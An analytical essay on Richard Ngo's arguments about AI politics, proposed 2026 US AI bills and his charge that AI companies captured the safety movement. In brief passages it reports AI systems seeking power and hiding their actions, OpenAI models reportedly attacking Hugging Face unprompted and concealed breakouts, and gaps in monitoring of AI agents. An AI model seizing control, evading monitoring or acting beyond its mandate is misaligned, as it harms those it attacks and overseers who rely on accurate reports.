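Later in 2024 Ngo gave a talk in Boston at a conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that has supplied much of AI safety's money and staff. He published the transcript as *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (Ngo, 2025). He argued that people worried about AI had become influential enough to do serious harm by mistake, for instance by centralising control over AI and so making it easier for an AI to seize that control. He said they therefore needed a theory of where the world was going. He offered a two-factor theory and told the audience to come up with a better one rather than believe his.

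One factor is that technology raises the returns to talent. An engineer at Google can make a change that reaches a billion people at once, and a founder as good as Elon Musk can make $200 billion. Ngo showed a chart on which the telephone took about 900 months, or 75 years, to reach 100 million users, while ChatGPT's bar was too short to see. Another chart showed each extra IQ point bringing about twice as much income to the younger of two generations as to the older.

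The other factor is the growth of bureaucracy, which he thinks spreads because it is so effective at keeping any one person from being blamed. He noted that the number of pages of regulation added each year has risen roughly linearly. If the government adds a + bt pages in year t, the total after T years is about aT + bT²/2, so the total grows with the square of time. This holds only if no rules are repealed, and pages are a crude measure of burden. His other figures are also unreliable. He has since marked a chart of government employment as incorrect. When a reader asked why federal spending looked so much lower than the roughly 50 percent of GDP he had mentioned, he answered that his graph probably included state spending but that this wouldn't explain the whole difference.

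Ngo's most striking evidence was that the American economy had grown far faster than Europe's over 20 years, which he put down to regulation. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum showed that population explains nearly all of the gap. Between 2000 and 2022 the American economy grew by about 55 percent and the European Union's by about 35 percent, while their populations grew by about 20 and 5 percent. Output per person therefore grew by a factor of

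1.55 / 1.20 ≈ 1.29 in the United States and 1.35 / 1.05 ≈ 1.29 in the EU.

Regulation could still affect the totals by keeping out immigrants, and it could keep European incomes lower without changing how fast they grow. But these figures don't support the claim that regulation made Europeans fall further behind.

### Two fears about AI

Ngo cares about the two factors mainly because he thinks they produce two different fears. People who worry about the growing reach of talented individuals see AI risk as anarchy. Making a better biological weapon used to take one of the world's best biologists, and in future it might take only someone with a chatbot. The obvious remedy is central control, with regulators watching the companies and keeping dangerous systems away from terrorists. Ngo associated this view with Democrats and East Coast elites.

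People who worry about bureaucracy see AI risk as concentration of power, in which a few people, organisations or AI systems gain control over advanced AI and, through it, over society. Whoever controls the AI that a whole country talks to could shape each conversation separately, whereas control of Facebook's algorithm allows only crude nudges to what users see. Their remedy is decentralisation and openness, which Ngo associated with Musk, West Coast elites and the Republicans. He leans this way, though he thinks both sides have a point and feared that they would end up almost at war.

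The remedy for each danger makes the other worse. A regulator strong enough to stop every terrorist is also an attractive target for capture, and a developer who publishes a model cannot take it back from people who have copied it. One reader thought the movement might eventually have to fight open-source developers, because biology favours attackers so heavily over defenders.

It also isn't always clear what counts as decentralisation. When OpenAI released a tool that let anyone make pictures in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, one reader said this spread power out. Another replied that power had moved from the studio to OpenAI, which could change or withdraw the tool. The reply is convincing, because the fear of concentrated power is about who controls a system, and five people can control a system that a billion people use.

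Ngo's political map drew more criticism than his distinction between the fears. Another reader pointed out that the American left has also long objected to concentrated power. Its critics of technology companies object that a handful of unaccountable firms shape political and economic life, and they want to use antitrust law to break those firms up. Many also distrust the surveillance company Palantir because of its ties to the security services. Ngo agreed about corporate power but replied that the Democrats had become the party of insiders, who find it hard to oppose the growth of the state. This reply narrows his claim considerably, since each party would then fear concentrated power where its opponents are strong.

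Musk's motives are a further difficulty. Ngo had said in the talk that Musk wanted his company xAI to build an AI that seeks the truth above all, which would decentralise control over information. A reader objected that xAI's chatbot had been instructed to suppress claims that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. The company blamed a new employee. Ngo thought this was weak evidence of Musk's own intentions, but he conceded that he had confused a political platform with a motive. He wrote that it would be more accurate to describe the motive as favouring decentralisation "until you're in a position where you can centralize power yourself". He found this slightly too cynical, because he thinks part of Musk believes in decentralisation on principle, but he guessed that the power-seeking part would win.

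This is a large concession. Anyone who doesn't yet hold power benefits from dispersing it, so support for openness is weak evidence of what a person would do with a monopoly. The important question is whether they would accept limits that still applied after they had won.

### Checks and balances against a single veto

Ngo's model for such limits is the US Constitution. Its framers wanted to prevent both anarchy and tyranny, so they divided power among institutions that could block one another. Ngo argued that the more important AI becomes, the more its regulation should resemble a constitution. An agency that can approve or veto each system's release is not enough, because neither side could trust the other to control it.

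He also wanted people to think about governing with AI as well as governing it. With existing tools, he said, governments can do little except stop AI or let it continue. A state that used AI throughout its own work, under strict principles, might be more efficient and have better safeguards. An AI might also offer a neutral opinion in a political dispute. Ngo admitted that he didn't know what this would look like. One problem is that somebody has to train the AI, and no party would accept a system as neutral if its rivals could alter it. Any checks would have to start with rules about who may train, change and inspect it.

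Proposals in Congress now offer a test of the argument about vetoes. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), Congress was considering three serious bills on the most advanced AI in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models and let the government block dangerous ones, which is a version of the veto.

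Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to what Ngo rejected, since a company would need a licence before it released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Both would leave testing to independent organisations, which at least separates the people who test a model from those who decide what happens to it. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block models that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Commerce Department's AI centre, CAISI, could also limit how fast a company's models become more capable. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three proposals, and it also puts the most power in one department.

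The draft does contain some checks. Its sponsors promise due process and describe the emergency power as "targeted", for use against a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). States could pass stricter laws of their own. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which would give people outside the government some power over companies.

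But these checks mostly guard against a regulator that is too lax. If the federal government approves a model that California considers dangerous, California can still restrict it. But if a Commerce Secretary halts one company's model to help a rival or punish a political enemy, no state can overrule the order, and the company's only protection is due process. The timetable makes this worse, because the Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halts almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. In the meantime, the Secretary would have something close to the bare veto that Ngo warned about.

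The argument for accepting that risk is that the government may otherwise act too slowly. Eighteen months is a very long time at the current pace of AI, and a constitution full of mutual vetoes is slow by design. But weakening the veto doesn't solve Ngo's problem either. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, a draft bill that the AI company Anthropic circulated in Congress arguably makes it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is today. That would reduce the government's power without creating any other body to restrain the companies. Ngo's argument calls for several institutions that are able to act, and none of these proposals does much to create them. Their main provisions also concern what companies build and release, and don't settle what a government may itself do with AI.

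The bills also show how quickly his description of the parties has become outdated. Hashim and colleagues note that the MONITOR Act, a Democrat's bill, would in effect write into law the approach that the Trump administration already follows. A Republican government has thus adopted the central control that Ngo expected from Democrats. Maloy, a Republican from Utah, has backed the most demanding of the three proposals.

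### Three ideas from the right

In July 2025 Ngo went beyond balancing the two sides and argued that right-wing politics is better equipped to deal with AGI. His first reason is that people's abilities will become much less equal. He starts from the philosopher Nathan Cofnas's claim that left-wing egalitarianism dominates intellectual life only because differences in intelligence between groups are taboo. Cofnas means racial groups and thinks the differences are innate, a view that mainstream genetics doesn't support. Ngo endorses the claim about the taboo but says that Cofnas doesn't take it far enough. Ngo argues that today's gaps will look small compared with those between ordinary people and people who use AI exceptionally well, people with brain-computer interfaces, genetically engineered people, and AIs themselves. He suggests the word "asymmetrist" for someone who would design a society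 around such gaps rather than try to remove them.

The prediction about AI is plausible, but it doesn't depend on Cofnas's argument, and it doesn't refute egalitarians. As one reader replied, the left has never denied that people with better tools or more capital can produce more. It disagrees with the right about who should get the proceeds. Another reader pointed to Marx's slogan, "From each according to his ability, to each according to his needs", which assumes that people's abilities differ. Most egalitarians hold that people deserve equal rights whatever their talents, and wider gaps would make those rights more important to the people at the bottom. Ngo says he can't yet state concisely what follows from his position.

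His second idea is protectionism. A small country that opens its markets to a much larger one gets richer at first, but over time it may lose control of its own affairs, as often happened when trade preceded colonial rule. Ngo argues that the whole human economy will soon be in the small country's position, facing companies that AIs run or that people have handed over to them. If those companies can base themselves in a lightly regulated haven and still sell everywhere, no government will be able to supervise them. Trade barriers would slow growth, but he thinks a society already struggling with the pace of change can accept that.

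Several readers answered that slower countries would lose. Qing China had one of the world's largest economies and tightly controlled foreign trade, and much smaller industrial powers came to dominate it. One reader thought the same reversal might take months or years with AGI. As an invented example, suppose a protectionist bloc starts out three times as large as the rest of the world and grows by 5 percent a year, while the rest grows by 20 percent. The bloc's lead shrinks by a factor of 1.20/1.05 ≈ 1.14 each year and is gone after ln 3 / ln 1.14, or a little over eight years.

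Ngo anticipated this objection. He thinks the United States and China together could deter everyone else from deploying AIs that seek power, provided the two trusted each other. Then the arithmetic above wouldn't matter, because they would stop the faster growth before it overtook them. But two governments would then decide which AIs the rest of humanity may use, which is a severe concentration of power. Ngo doesn't explain what would check it.

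National conservatism, the third idea, holds that a government should put a particular people first, one with a shared history and a common future. Ngo defends it by arguing that the American victory technologists on the right talk about might not benefit Americans. A fully automated country could have a booming economy and a powerful army while doing nothing for its people. States have had to look after their citizens at least partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and AI could end that need. Ngo adds that a government can't serve all of humanity equally, because its own citizens rightly expect to come first.

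However, using a nation's boundary to settle who ought to benefit doesn't make rulers comply. Ngo praises China's government for running the country for its own people, though he says it has many flaws. But its citizens can't vote it out, and censorship makes it hard to learn whether they agree with him. He doesn't want the West to copy the censorship. He would like a nation to have some voluntary way to discuss its future that gives more weight to people with something at stake, so that the most persuasive voices aren't all AIs.

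Foreigners fare even worse. An Australian reader feared that if America alone controlled AGI, it would use it to benefit Americans and do catastrophic harm to everyone else. The reader wished for a law making all human beings citizens of whichever country develops AGI first. A milder proposal was that a state should benefit everyone but favour its own citizens, much as many Americans already give some of their money abroad. Ngo's argument is compatible with this proposal, since a state can put its citizens first and still give something to others.

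The most general objection came from a reader who thought liberalism was a better starting point than the ideas of the left or the right. In this reader's view, other systems rely on coercion or on majorities imposing their will, so they face crises of legitimacy as the stakes rise. A liberal government may still restrict trade to control AI, but it has to justify each restriction on individual freedom. Others replied that liberalism had depended on lucky circumstances: no group was able enough to dominate the rest completely, rulers died of old age, and people with very different values gained more by trading than by fighting. An AI that needs nothing from humans would gain nothing by trading with them, so it would lack that reason to leave them in peace.

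That reply shows that liberal habits might not survive AGI without help. It doesn't favour nationalism, because a nationalist government with an automated army and economy would need its people just as little. Under either system, citizens would have to secure enforceable limits on the state while it still depended on their work and consent.

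## Ngo's charge that AI companies captured the AI safety movement

In *What just happened?* (2026), Ngo argues that people who joined AI companies to make AI safe did some of the companies' most important work, while fear of losing influence kept them from criticising their employers. This accusation against researchers is much harsher than his complaint that advocates of AI regulation had tailored their positions to Washington. The post is part of a planned series of five on the past decade of alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

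### Pessimization

Alignment researchers wanted alignment to advance faster than capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do. Ngo thinks they mostly achieved the reverse. He calls this pessimization, a movement's tendency to bring about the outcome it set out to prevent. He doesn't claim to know that faster progress in AI has been bad for the world, but he argues that people who tend to produce the opposite of what they intend shouldn't be trusted with great power, and neither should a community that fails to hold them to account.

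Ngo blames an approach he calls "pragmatic alignment". Its adherents justified projects by their expected consequences and almost never challenged anyone who misused such arguments. A researcher might argue that a rival would build the same system anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so someone who wants a prestigious job can usually find a scenario in which taking it helps.

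Ngo finds the same error in a 2017 grant. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, gave OpenAI $30 million in return for a board seat. Donors had pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, so the grant looked like 3 percent of its funding. But donors reportedly gave only about $133 million, which made Open Philanthropy's share about 23 percent. Open Philanthropy could hardly have known that the others would give so much less than they had pledged, but the board seat suggests that it expected its money to matter.

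Another common argument concerned "overhangs". If computing power accumulates while methods lag behind, a later discovery could make AI improve very suddenly, so it may be safer to make the easy improvements now. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, has used a version of this argument to defend his work. He thought it would be significantly better if the training runs that produce transformative AI cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because that would leave less room for a sudden increase in spending. Ngo replies that progress builds on itself, so starting earlier usually means getting further. He adds that each advocate assumed some other bottleneck would hold AI back, and that together they found reasons to loosen nearly every bottleneck. This is a strong objection to the movement's reasoning as a whole, but it doesn't refute Christiano's version,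 since a gradual rise in spending could be safer than a sudden one even if it begins sooner.

### What the researchers built

Around 2018, Christiano and others proposed ways for people to supervise AIs more capable than themselves. The engineering that followed was mostly reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Ngo says that someone who cared only about capabilities would have done much the same. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, led the effort to build larger language models, partly on the grounds that safety research needed them. Other safety-minded researchers there worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, because looking things up might make a model more honest. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, and its launch drew many billions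 of dollars into AI.

Senior scientists at DeepMind had expected intelligence to come from agents acting in virtual worlds, and paid little attention to OpenAI's early language models. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, then joined from OpenAI and argued that language was enough. In 2020 he and a colleague began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has since said that RLHF was necessary to build a real chatbot.

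Anthropic's first paper described a general language assistant as a laboratory for alignment. Ngo finds this absurd, because the researchers were building a capable assistant to have something to align. He credits the company with holding back its chatbot Claude before ChatGPT came out. But he says it later began advancing the frontier of AI, and that no employee publicly resigned over the change.

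Ngo shows convincingly that people concerned about safety led much of this work, but how much they changed the course of AI is harder to show. Ngo rejects the journalist Karen Hao's view that large language models could only have come from OpenAI, because computing power was improving anyway. So the researchers may have brought these systems forward by some years, or by only a few months. The best evidence that they made a difference comes from DeepMind, whose priorities changed after Irving arrived with a particular argument. But OpenAI published GPT-3 in the same year that DeepMind began work on Gopher, and GPT-3's success might have persuaded DeepMind without him.

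There is a similar dispute about RLHF. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good dialogue. Ngo points to an earlier experiment in which OpenAI's raters preferred a model trained with RLHF to one about 135 times larger that had learned from examples. The researcher Beth Barnes objects that training had probably fitted the smaller model to those raters' tastes. If the public's tastes were similar, RLHF could still have made ChatGPT more popular, but the experiment can't show by how much.

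Ngo's argument is weaker when he infers motives. Some researchers had defended language models as a safer route to advanced AI than reinforcement learning. Alignment researchers at all three companies then scaled up language models and added RLHF, which Ngo takes as significant evidence that the defence was insincere. But people who honestly believed they needed capable models to study would have done the same. One LessWrong reader suggested a simpler explanation for the whole history: capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, so even a sincere attempt at both would mostly have advanced capabilities.

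Ngo partly answers this objection by arguing that if two groups each do harm, and either alone would have been enough to cause it, both are responsible. That is a reasonable view of blame, but he also calls the alignment field one of the biggest forces behind the growth of capabilities. To support that claim, he would need to estimate how much later the same systems would have appeared without the field.

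### Fear of losing influence

Ngo's evidence about silence comes partly from his own conduct. When he reread one of the few early discussions of how the community treated AI companies, he found that he had voted strongly against the post. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He also remembers that when he worked there, Sam Altman, its chief executive, argued that faster progress in algorithms would reduce an overhang of computing power. Altman later planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add computing power. Ngo concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives, although a change of plan would look much the same from outside.

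Ngo describes something closer to self-deception than to preference falsification. He flinched from the thought that Altman might be insincere, and did so before he had formed an opinion to hide. This makes the problem harder to solve, because a few brave dissenters can reassure people who secretly agree with them, but not people who have avoided thinking about the question.

Ngo singles out Christiano because he was the most influential of the researchers, and says that most of the others, including himself, did no better. He has found no public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's years there. He understands that Christiano privately opposed Amodei's push for larger models. If so, outsiders could not have known, and some treated Christiano's good reputation as a reason to trust OpenAI's strategy.

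### Christiano joins the board

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed Christiano to its board and to the committee that oversees safety across OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was also joining the company's board, but according to the foundation's announcement he is only a non-voting observer on that board. The appointment limits what he can do for the government as a senior adviser on AI testing. He will take no part in its work on matters concerning OpenAI or in its evaluation of any models.

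Christiano gives his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026). He thinks companies may soon automate AI research, which could produce superintelligent systems within months. Developers currently train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, and he fears this could lead the agents to seek power and hide their actions. He puts the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He believes governments will have to coordinate to make the risk acceptable, but that a company can already slow down, improve its safeguards and share evidence about the dangers. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk if it handled the situation well.

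Ngo said he was sad and disappointed. He wrote that working at OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, to behave with little integrity, and that fear of displeasing executives had governed many of his own actions there. When the board tried to fire Altman, several senior safety researchers pushed hard to bring him back because they were scared of losing their influence. Ngo also objected to the timing of the appointment, which he said came only weeks after OpenAI's models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own initiative, and days after news that OpenAI had hidden details of earlier breakouts from outside investigators. Unless Christiano committed to openness and showed he was willing to be fired for it, Ngo expected him mainly to help OpenAI deflect criticism.

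Ngo also gave up his membership of Constellation, an office that houses several AI safety organisations, because he considers Christiano the biggest influence on its strategy. One reader doubted that Christiano had this much influence, since he seemed to have largely stopped writing for that community when he joined the government. Ngo tried to keep his criticism in proportion by removing a condemnation from an early draft and calling Christiano far more morally serious than the executives at OpenAI or Anthropic.

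One of Ngo's complaints was that Christiano expressed only excitement about OpenAI. This is unfair to Christiano's longer statement, which includes OpenAI among the companies not on track to make the risk acceptable. But Christiano also says that joining is neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and readers discussing the statement understood that he had softened his tone because he was now a director. In the same discussion, he confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2021 and had never addressed it publicly. One reader who had worried about this found his explanation reasonable, and trusted him to resign and say why if the role proved useless.

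### Quitting and dissent inside a company

A LessWrong writer urged staff at AI companies not to resign in protest, but to stay and agitate from inside while refusing to work and giving away their pay. Ngo replied that resigning creates common knowledge, because everyone can see it and knows that everyone else can too. Outsiders can't easily check whether an employee is resisting from inside, and the employee can easily invent excuses for staying. He added that strikers normally lose their wages, while these employees would by default keep receiving very large salaries, which makes their protest less credible.

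Ngo is right that a resignation is easy to verify, but it may be hard to tell whether it is a protest. He says he deserves little credit for leaving OpenAI, because the main cause was the break-up of his team, and nobody could infer a protest from his departure. To be understood as a protest, a resignation therefore needs a public explanation, which a non-disparagement agreement prevents.

A researcher from Alignment of Complex Systems, a group in Prague, raised a different difficulty. Ngo praises Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and then warned the public about AI, but the researcher argued that a more scrupulous Kokotajlo would never have joined, and few people would have heard of him. The researcher's group had decided not to develop some promising ideas for improving language models, got almost no credit for it, and had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Ngo replied that communities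 that reward such refusals will achieve more in the long run. He conceded that he gives this advice with money and prestige he earned at OpenAI, and that his younger self might not have learned the lesson without seeing a famous institution fail up close.

### Whether anything else would have worked

Some readers defended a division of labour in which a few thoughtful people give up their public voice to join powerful institutions while others stay independent. On that view, the value of Christiano's seat depends on what his committee can do. It can halt the release of a model under an agreement with California's attorney general, but one reader pointed out that most of the danger comes earlier, when a company trains a model and uses it internally. People can also work closely with a company and still criticise it, at least when the company has agreed to the scrutiny. METR, an evaluation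 group that Ngo places in Christiano's circle, did so in an October 2026 report on gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents.

Other critics doubt the movement had a better option. In *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026), a LessWrong writer argues that if winning a fight inside a company takes half the staff and the safety faction has 5 percent, it should recruit before it confronts anyone. Most of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman when the board tried to remove him. The writer adds that a pact to slow down among OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic might not have held, because in July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI matched one of OpenAI's leading models on an index of capabilities. The writer accepts that trusting Anthropic too much could be a mistake, but can't find another plan. These are good reasons to think open criticism would have failed to stop the race,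 but weaker reasons for keeping quiet, since criticism could still have warned new recruits and donors about what they were supporting.

The outsiders' record isn't obviously better. Another reader said that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which did much of the early work on alignment and which Ngo admires, had spent years planning to build a self-improving AI with a small team. Ngo doubted that this summary was fair, and said that such a plan would at least have failed gracefully because its first step was theory. The head of Anthropic's team for supervising advanced AI also objected to Ngo's standards for research, arguing that restricting which questions scientists may ask is contrary to scientific progress.

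When people ask what they should do instead, Ngo says it is their job to find an alternative or else "go sit on a beach". He does offer some principles. People should state publicly which beliefs their decisions depend on, and admit it when those beliefs prove wrong. They should be willing to give up money, prestige or power. And they should choose as if they were choosing for many people besides themselves, an idea close to the functional decision theory he applies to protesters. He thinks someone who followed this last rule would be much less likely to join an unethical company to limit the harm it does. But if every cautious researcher followed it, the companies would employ only people who worry less. Ngo and Christiano disagree about whether that would be safer, and no one can use the rule to settle the question without making the kind of forecast that Ngo distrusts.

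Shortly before the series appeared, Ngo lost a job offer over his public statements. The offer came from Resolution, a new alignment organisation that Irving helped to found, according to *Resolution (fka Sequent)*. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* lists Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as Resolution's only initial funder. By Ngo's account, Resolution withdrew the offer after he told its leaders about his politics curriculum, which covers subjects such as the feminisation of academia and racial differences in IQ. He says they feared that his opinions would put off other recruits, that Irving was more concerned about his tweets, and that Irving claimed he would have done the same over equivalent left-wing posts. Ngo argues that intellectual taboos do more harm than people expect. He thinks they left intellectuals unprepared for the populist upheavals of the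 past decade, and that they keep AI researchers from learning what colonialism can teach about how the strong treat the weak. Some critics objected to his conduct rather than to open inquiry. He had reposted an account called Department of Deportations, whose other posts they considered cruel and racist. Ngo said he had reposted it only once, without knowing about the other posts. He agreed that they were distasteful but refused to call them reprehensible, and later admitted that his first reply had been defensive. An employer can protect staff who reach unpopular conclusions and still decline to hire someone whose public behaviour demeans potential colleagues. But if Resolution withdrew the offer because other people might object, its staff now have a motive to hide their opinions.
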